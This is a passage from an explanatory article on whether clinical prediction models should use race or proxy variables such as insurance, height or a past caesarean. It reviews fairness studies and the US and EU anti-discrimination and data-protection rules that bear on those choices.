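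Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that the new version came significantly closer to identifying infections equally often in Black and other children. To assess whether the children would be better off, they drew up a tree of the decisions (whether to insert a catheter and whether to give antibiotics) and their possible results, gave each result a value, and averaged the values, weighted by probability, to get an *expected utility*.

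The new version changed the decision for 34 of 112 Black children, newly recommending a catheter for 27 and no longer recommending one for 7. Among 180 other children, it newly recommended a catheter for 8 and no longer recommended one for 35. Expected utility was similar, at 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one. The gap between the groups narrowed from 0.0151 to 0.0068, but Anderson and colleagues report that this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). They conclude that fairer predictions do not necessarily lead to fairer outcomes.

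Even many changed recommendations may have little total effect, because a child whose recommendation changes is usually close to the cut-off, where the benefits and harms of a catheter nearly balance. But this study is weak evidence that the revision had no effect. The change in the gap was 0.0083 with a standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally give a p-value far below 0.05, so one of those figures is hard to trust. The values in the tree are also based on what an insurer or family might pay, so a catheter's pain and an infection's lasting damage count only to the extent that they affect those payments.

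### The case for keeping race

The more direct measure is sometimes recorded less well for some people than for others. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied family history of colorectal cancer, a risk factor for the disease. Their data covered 77,836 adults in the American South, 69.1% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they had more cancer themselves.

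Zink and colleagues compared a race-blind model of cancer risk with one that included race and let the weight on family history differ by race. A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer within ten years by 1.74 for white participants and by 0.98 for Black participants, but a race-blind model has to give it the same weight for everyone. The race-blind model predicted too little cancer for Black participants and too much for white ones. The race-aware model was better calibrated for both groups, though the overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half that the race-aware model ranked as riskier, compared with 66.1% for the race-blind model, so removing race would have made Black patients less likely to get screening.

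Unequal data quality probably explains only a small part of that last result. If another 5% of Black participants had an unrecorded family history that raised their odds of cancer by 80%, the group's average odds would rise by about 4%. But in the model, the odds were 38% higher for Black participants than for white participants without a reported family history. Most of the shift must come from something else, such as the differences in screening, access to care and environment that Zink and colleagues mention. The study shows that including race can correct for inputs that nobody measured, as well as for inputs measured badly.

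The dispute over FRAX concerns a calculator that gives Black patients lower scores. FRAX estimates the ten-year risk of a major fracture from osteoporosis, and its American version includes race and ethnicity. A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research recommended estimates without them, according to ASBMR's *Task Force Report Identifies Lack of Diversity in Research Data* (2024). Kanis, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care*, replied for the International Osteoporosis Foundation that race should stay. (Kanis led the development of FRAX.)

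*Racial and ethnic difference in the risk of fractures*, which combines many American studies, found that fracture risk was 54% lower for Black people than for white people, 45% lower for Asian Americans and 34% lower for Hispanic people. For a 65-year-old woman with bone density at the usual threshold for osteoporosis and no other risk factors, FRAX gives a risk of 18% if she is white and 7.5% if she is Black. A formula without race would give both women the same figure. Kanis and colleagues argue that many Black, Asian and Hispanic women would then take drugs they don't need, with side effects such as unusual fractures of the thigh bone.

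They also say that removing race from FRAX would harm accuracy at least as much as removing history of a previous fracture. They infer this from how far each factor moves the estimate, and they didn't test a version without race. Their own evidence also shows that race is a proxy for something else, since Black Americans have far more fractures than Black people in Africa. The American adjustment would therefore be wrong elsewhere.

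### The strongest objections

The strongest objection to race-aware models comes from kidney medicine. Horsfall and colleagues describe a common equation that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, on the assumption that they had more muscle. The adjustment delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. FRAX, a fracture risk calculator, also lowers Black patients' estimated need for care. The ASBMR reports that Black women are six times less likely than white women to be referred for a bone scan, and more likely to die or become disabled after a hip fracture.

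Defenders of including race can answer that the kidney adjustment rested on a poor explanation, while the FRAX adjustment rests on counted fractures. Doctors could overlook a cracked vertebra more often in Black women, which would make the recorded risk too low, but almost all patients with a broken hip go to hospital, and Black women break their hips far less often. If a fracture does more harm to Black women, that is a reason to start treating them at a lower estimated risk. Inflating the risk estimate would have a similar effect, but the size of the adjustment would be accidental and doctors couldn't see the reason for it.

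The strongest objection to race-blind models is that they can underestimate risk for the patients whom removing race was meant to protect, as in the cancer study. Better records would help, but patients who need screening this year can't wait for them. Some scores performed as well after researchers dropped race, so the problem isn't universal, and each model needs its own check of calibration by group.

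Whether to remove a proxy probably depends most on the outcome being predicted. Cancers and hip fractures are physical events that are recorded fairly reliably for every group, so a race term that improves calibration against them is likely to help. Hospital admission, however, is a doctor's decision. When Licoppe and colleagues added race to their admission model, it flagged fewer of the Black patients whom the hospital had admitted. Better agreement with past decisions does not justify including race if those decisions were unfair.

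### Height, insurance and a past caesarean

The imaginary admission model from the start received a patient's height, insurance and past caesarean. The table applies each option to these variables.

| Option | Height | Insurance | Past caesarean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Harmless unless size affects the outcome, as it does on a ventilator | Removes a weak clue to race and a sign of trouble getting care | Costs little in most models but removes a major risk factor in obstetrics |
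| Subtract the group average | Treats a tall woman and a taller man as the same size | Can reveal every patient's race | Can reveal every patient's sex, even without a caesarean |
| Set cut-offs by group | Requires sex at the time of use | Requires race at the time of use | Requires sex at the time of use |
| Measure something more direct | Lung size, or predicted body weight | Whether the patient has a regular doctor or has put off care | The type of scar on the womb |
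| Keep it and monitor | Check errors by sex and by height | Check errors by race and by type of insurance | Check errors among women with and without one |

The test suggested earlier for social variables also decides whether to keep height. If height doesn't predict admission among patients of the same sex, the model can do without it. A variable for caesarean delivery belongs in any model of labour or pregnancy. In a general admission model, the developers could use it only for pregnant patients, for whom it matters medically.

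Insurance is the hardest variable to decide on, because its effect depends on how the hospital uses the score. A model trained on admissions would copy any tendency of doctors to admit insured patients more readily, so insurance should be left out of its inputs but kept for audits. When the hospital uses the score to offer extra help to patients likely to return, insurance may identify people who need that help.

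Keeping a variable also commits the hospital to monitoring that may take a long time to detect harm. If a model flags 70 of the first 100 admitted patients from a small group, its true sensitivity for that group could be from about 61% to 79%.

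## What do anti-discrimination rules say about proxies in clinical tools?

Under American law, whether a proxy is unlawful depends mostly on why someone chose it, while under European law it depends more on how closely the variable tracks race or sex, regardless of intent. A hospital that replaces race with a neighbourhood index in a model could therefore have more to explain under American law than under European law.

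### What American hospitals have to look for

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health reform law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a provision on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210, to its regulations under the Act (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). The provision bars hospitals from discriminating through their use of such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" one of the protected attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

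The last two duties began on 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity but left this provision in place, and its wording was the same in July 2026 as in 2024. It covers both paper flowcharts and neural networks if they support clinical decisions, but not software used only for billing, scheduling or staffing.

HHS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that hospitals don't have to identify every tool whose inputs measure race or sex indirectly, because there are so many indirect measures. But it added that Section 1557 prohibits proxy discrimination in general, so a hospital can still break the law by using a proxy. HHS also told hospitals to be careful with tools known to use indirect measures.

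In the imaginary admission model, height and insurance are indirect measures. The past caesarean is less clear, because the regulation defines sex discrimination to include discrimination based on pregnancy or related conditions. A record of a caesarean therefore arguably measures sex directly, in the legal sense. A preferred-language field raises the same question, because the regulation treats primary language as part of national origin.

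Age probably matters more in practice. It is a protected attribute and an input to almost every clinical model, so hospitals have to identify almost every model. The rule's text doesn't limit the duty to reduce "the risk of discrimination" to the attribute that made the tool subject to the rule. On that reading, a hospital might have to check a model for racial bias because it uses age, even if it doesn't use race. HHS didn't say this explicitly, and it expected that hospitals could often satisfy the duty for age by showing a good clinical reason for using the variable.

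### What counts as a reasonable effort

HHS said it would judge each case on its facts. It expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It may also consider whether the hospital customised the tool or used it as the developer intended, what the developer told the hospital, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. Hospitals needn't obtain a vendor's training data, but if they have reason to believe that a tool uses race or could discriminate, they should consult public sources or ask the vendor.

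Hospitals can't easily claim they were unaware of concerns about the best-known calculators, because HHS named tools for kidney function, vaginal birth after caesarean, urinary tract infections, fractures and lung function as possible sources of racial discrimination when it proposed the rule in 2022. Developers have since removed race from several of these. HHS declined to require any particular step to mitigate discrimination. It gave switching to the kidney equation without race as an example of adequate mitigation and mentioned staff training and monitoring as other options. It also rejected a request for a safe harbour for hospitals that use a tool as its developer intended.

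None of this requires an attribute-recovery test, and the rule may even discourage one, because a hospital that finds its inputs reveal race then has a tool "known" to use indirect measures. But avoiding the test is also risky, since HHS's standard also covers what a hospital *should* know, and having a process for evaluating tools counts in the hospital's favour.

The rules are weakest on enforcement. HHS investigates complaints and can open its own reviews, but it declined to require hospitals to tell patients which tools they use. Patients sent home because of a low score will therefore rarely know they were scored, so they are unlikely to complain.

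### The disclosure rule that is about to end

HHS expected hospitals to learn about their tools partly from disclosures required by a second regulation, which governs vendors of health-record software. Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, such as who built and paid for it, its intended population and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026)). According to a health technology association's summary, HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024), the list includes whether the tool uses data on race, ethnicity, language, gender identity or social determinants of health. It also includes how fair the predictions are in test data, and in the hospital's own data where such results exist. The requirement applies regardless of the tool's risk (DLA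 Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023)).

This disclosure requirement was more useful for finding proxies than Section 1557's duty to identify tools. A vendor whose model used a deprivation index had to disclose that it used a social determinant, while Section 1557 did not require a hospital to look for one.

On 26 October 2026 ONC, the HHS office responsible for health IT, finalised a rule that eliminates the requirement for these "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC dropped some of the other changes it had proposed in December 2025. It justifies the rule as a way to reduce vendors' costs and make it easier for new companies to enter the market (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The rule takes effect on 27 December, and parts of it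 on 1 January 2027. Until then vendors still have to provide the information.

The new rule doesn't change Section 1557's regulations, so hospitals keep their duty but lose a source of information that HHS had counted on. They can write the same questions into their contracts with vendors, but a rural clinic, unlike a large hospital system, probably can't insist on answers.

### Proxies that nobody chose

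Since developers rarely pick a variable in order to sort patients by race, most proxies are hard to challenge as intentional discrimination.

In *Schmitt v. Kaiser* (2020), a federal appeals case about disability under Section 1557, the plaintiffs objected to a health plan that covered no treatment for hearing loss except cochlear implants. According to a brief CVS (2020) filed in another case, the court held that the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly shown that the plan used hearing treatment as a proxy to target people with hearing disabilities. It let them try again by giving facts about the "fit" between the proxy and the group. By that standard, a past caesarean is a very good proxy for being a woman, unlike insurance, which fits any racial group badly.

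The other legal route is *disparate impact*, which concerns neutral practices that burden one group more than another without adequate justification. It requires no proof of intent, so it suits machine learning much better. But the federal government has been abandoning it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact test from its own regulations under Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The repeal did not change HHS's separate Title VI regulations, which contained a similar test and which the Section 1557 rule incorporates. But the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the Title VI test, so it has little effect when the government chooses not to enforce it.

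### Choosing a neighbourhood index in place of race

A hospital that deliberately replaces race with a deprivation index is in a different position from one whose model relies on a proxy nobody chose, because the hospital selected the variable for a reason that involved race.

In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance on proxies to organisations that receive federal money. It described a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation selects it because it correlates with or can substitute for race, or adopts it to favour or disfavour a racial group. One example was recruiting in certain areas mainly because of their racial make-up. The guidance isn't binding law, but it indicates what the department might investigate.

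Suppose a hospital uses a readmission model to choose which patients get calls from a nurse. Developers remove race, see Black patients' scores fall, try several neighbourhood indices and keep the one that best restores the old scores. A critic would call that index a textbook substitute for race. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions also warned that institutions can't do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly. As in college admissions, places are limited, so each patient who moves up the call list displaces another.

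The hospital would answer that a poor white patient in a deprived area gets the same boost as a Black neighbour. Under *Feeney*, the veterans' preference case described earlier, knowing that a rule will affect groups differently isn't the same as adopting it for that purpose. The closest precedent may be a Boston plan that allocated places at selective public schools partly by postcode. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2023, although officials had openly discussed racial balance, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The Section 1557 regulation also allows "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that have limited a group's access to care, and HHS wrote that hospitals may use tools that address health disparities as long as the use isn't itself discriminatory. (Neither provision settles much, since whether the index discriminates is the point in dispute.)

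How well the hospital could defend the index probably depends on its records. The best evidence would be that the index predicts readmission among patients of the same race, as the Social Vulnerability Index did for covid admissions in Alabama. A memo praising the index for how much it reduced the weight on race would hurt the hospital's case most. An index that counts minority residents would be harder to defend than one built from income and housing. A patient's own answers about transport or housing would be easier to defend than either index.

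### Europe's two kinds of discrimination

European Union law distinguishes *direct* discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic, from *indirect* discrimination, in which a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination if its aim is legitimate and its means are proportionate, but it generally can't justify direct discrimination. A claimant doesn't have to prove intent. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against charging men and women different insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

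*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for when an algorithm's use of a proxy counts as direct discrimination, based on two relationships borrowed from Tschantz. The first, *proxy capacity*, requires the variable to be "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic, as the Court of Justice held that pregnancy is to sex. The second, *proxy use*, requires the variable to have made a significant difference to someone's less favourable treatment, though it needn't be the main cause.

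Courts haven't said exactly how closely a criterion must match a protected characteristic for its use to count as direct discrimination. British judges require that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In their standard example, a council let people of pension age into its swimming pool free when women's pension age was 60 and men's was 65. Only men lost out, so the policy discriminated directly, even though men over 65 also swam free. The Court of Justice has gone somewhat further. It held that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief could discriminate directly by religion because some religions require head coverings, even though the ban might also affect a few people who wear large signs for political reasons.

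Weerts and colleagues infer that the link between the criterion and the protected characteristic has to be deterministic, not just probable. They suggest asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for that characteristic. Pregnancy meets this test, because a woman would not have been pregnant but for her sex. By contrast, the Court of Justice of the EU has held that a person's country of birth doesn't establish their ethnic origin.

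On this test a past caesarean is inextricably linked to sex, and a general admission model that lowered patients' scores for one would be at serious legal risk. Height isn't linked to sex in this way, because a low score for short patients would also affect short men. Insurance and deprivation indices aren't inextricably linked to race, however strongly they correlate with it, since patients of every race live in deprived areas. Hospitals could use these variables if they had good enough reasons to justify the effects. Under the preamble to the EU directive on sex discrimination in goods and services, differences in health care that result from physical differences between men and women aren't discrimination, which should protect the separate ventilator formulas.

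A combination of inputs can be inextricably linked to a characteristic even when no single input is. In one of Weerts and colleagues' examples, a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, but anyone who attended and is over a certain age is male. The *correlation remover* could accidentally create such a link, as it did with the Medicaid entry described earlier.

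Weerts and colleagues recommend looking for links between a variable and a protected attribute with tables of counts as well as summary measures. In American income data, the mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but all but one of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" were men. For combinations of variables, they recommend testing whether the type of model that the organisation uses for its decisions can predict the protected attribute.

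The framework is meant to find warning signs, and a model that passes could still discriminate directly in some other way. The cases also concern simple rules written by people, and courts have not yet settled how many variables they would combine.

### Using race data to check for bias

All these tests require data on patients' race, and the law on such data also differs. American hospitals routinely record race, and federal privacy rules let them use records to assess and improve the quality of care without each patient's permission. Setting a separate cut-off for each race is much riskier legally than comparing error rates by race, even if an audit prompted the change, because only the cut-offs treat patients differently.

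EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of data, which organisations generally may not process without a specific exception, such as explicit consent. Sex isn't a special category, so auditing a model for sex bias is legally simpler. Guessing race from names doesn't avoid the restriction, because the Court of Justice has held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact get the same protection.

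Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, creates an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also pseudonymise the special-category data where possible, restrict and document access to it, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

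The high-risk category includes systems that triage emergency patients and medical devices that need outside certification. The Act's original timetable applied these provisions to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest for triage systems and August 2028 at the latest for medical devices. It also proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems but don't build them. As first passed, the exception covers a hospital that builds its own triage model but not one that buys a model and wants to check it on its own patients. The exception permits the use of race data but does not require it. Hospitals that have never recorded race would have to start asking patients before they could run these audits.
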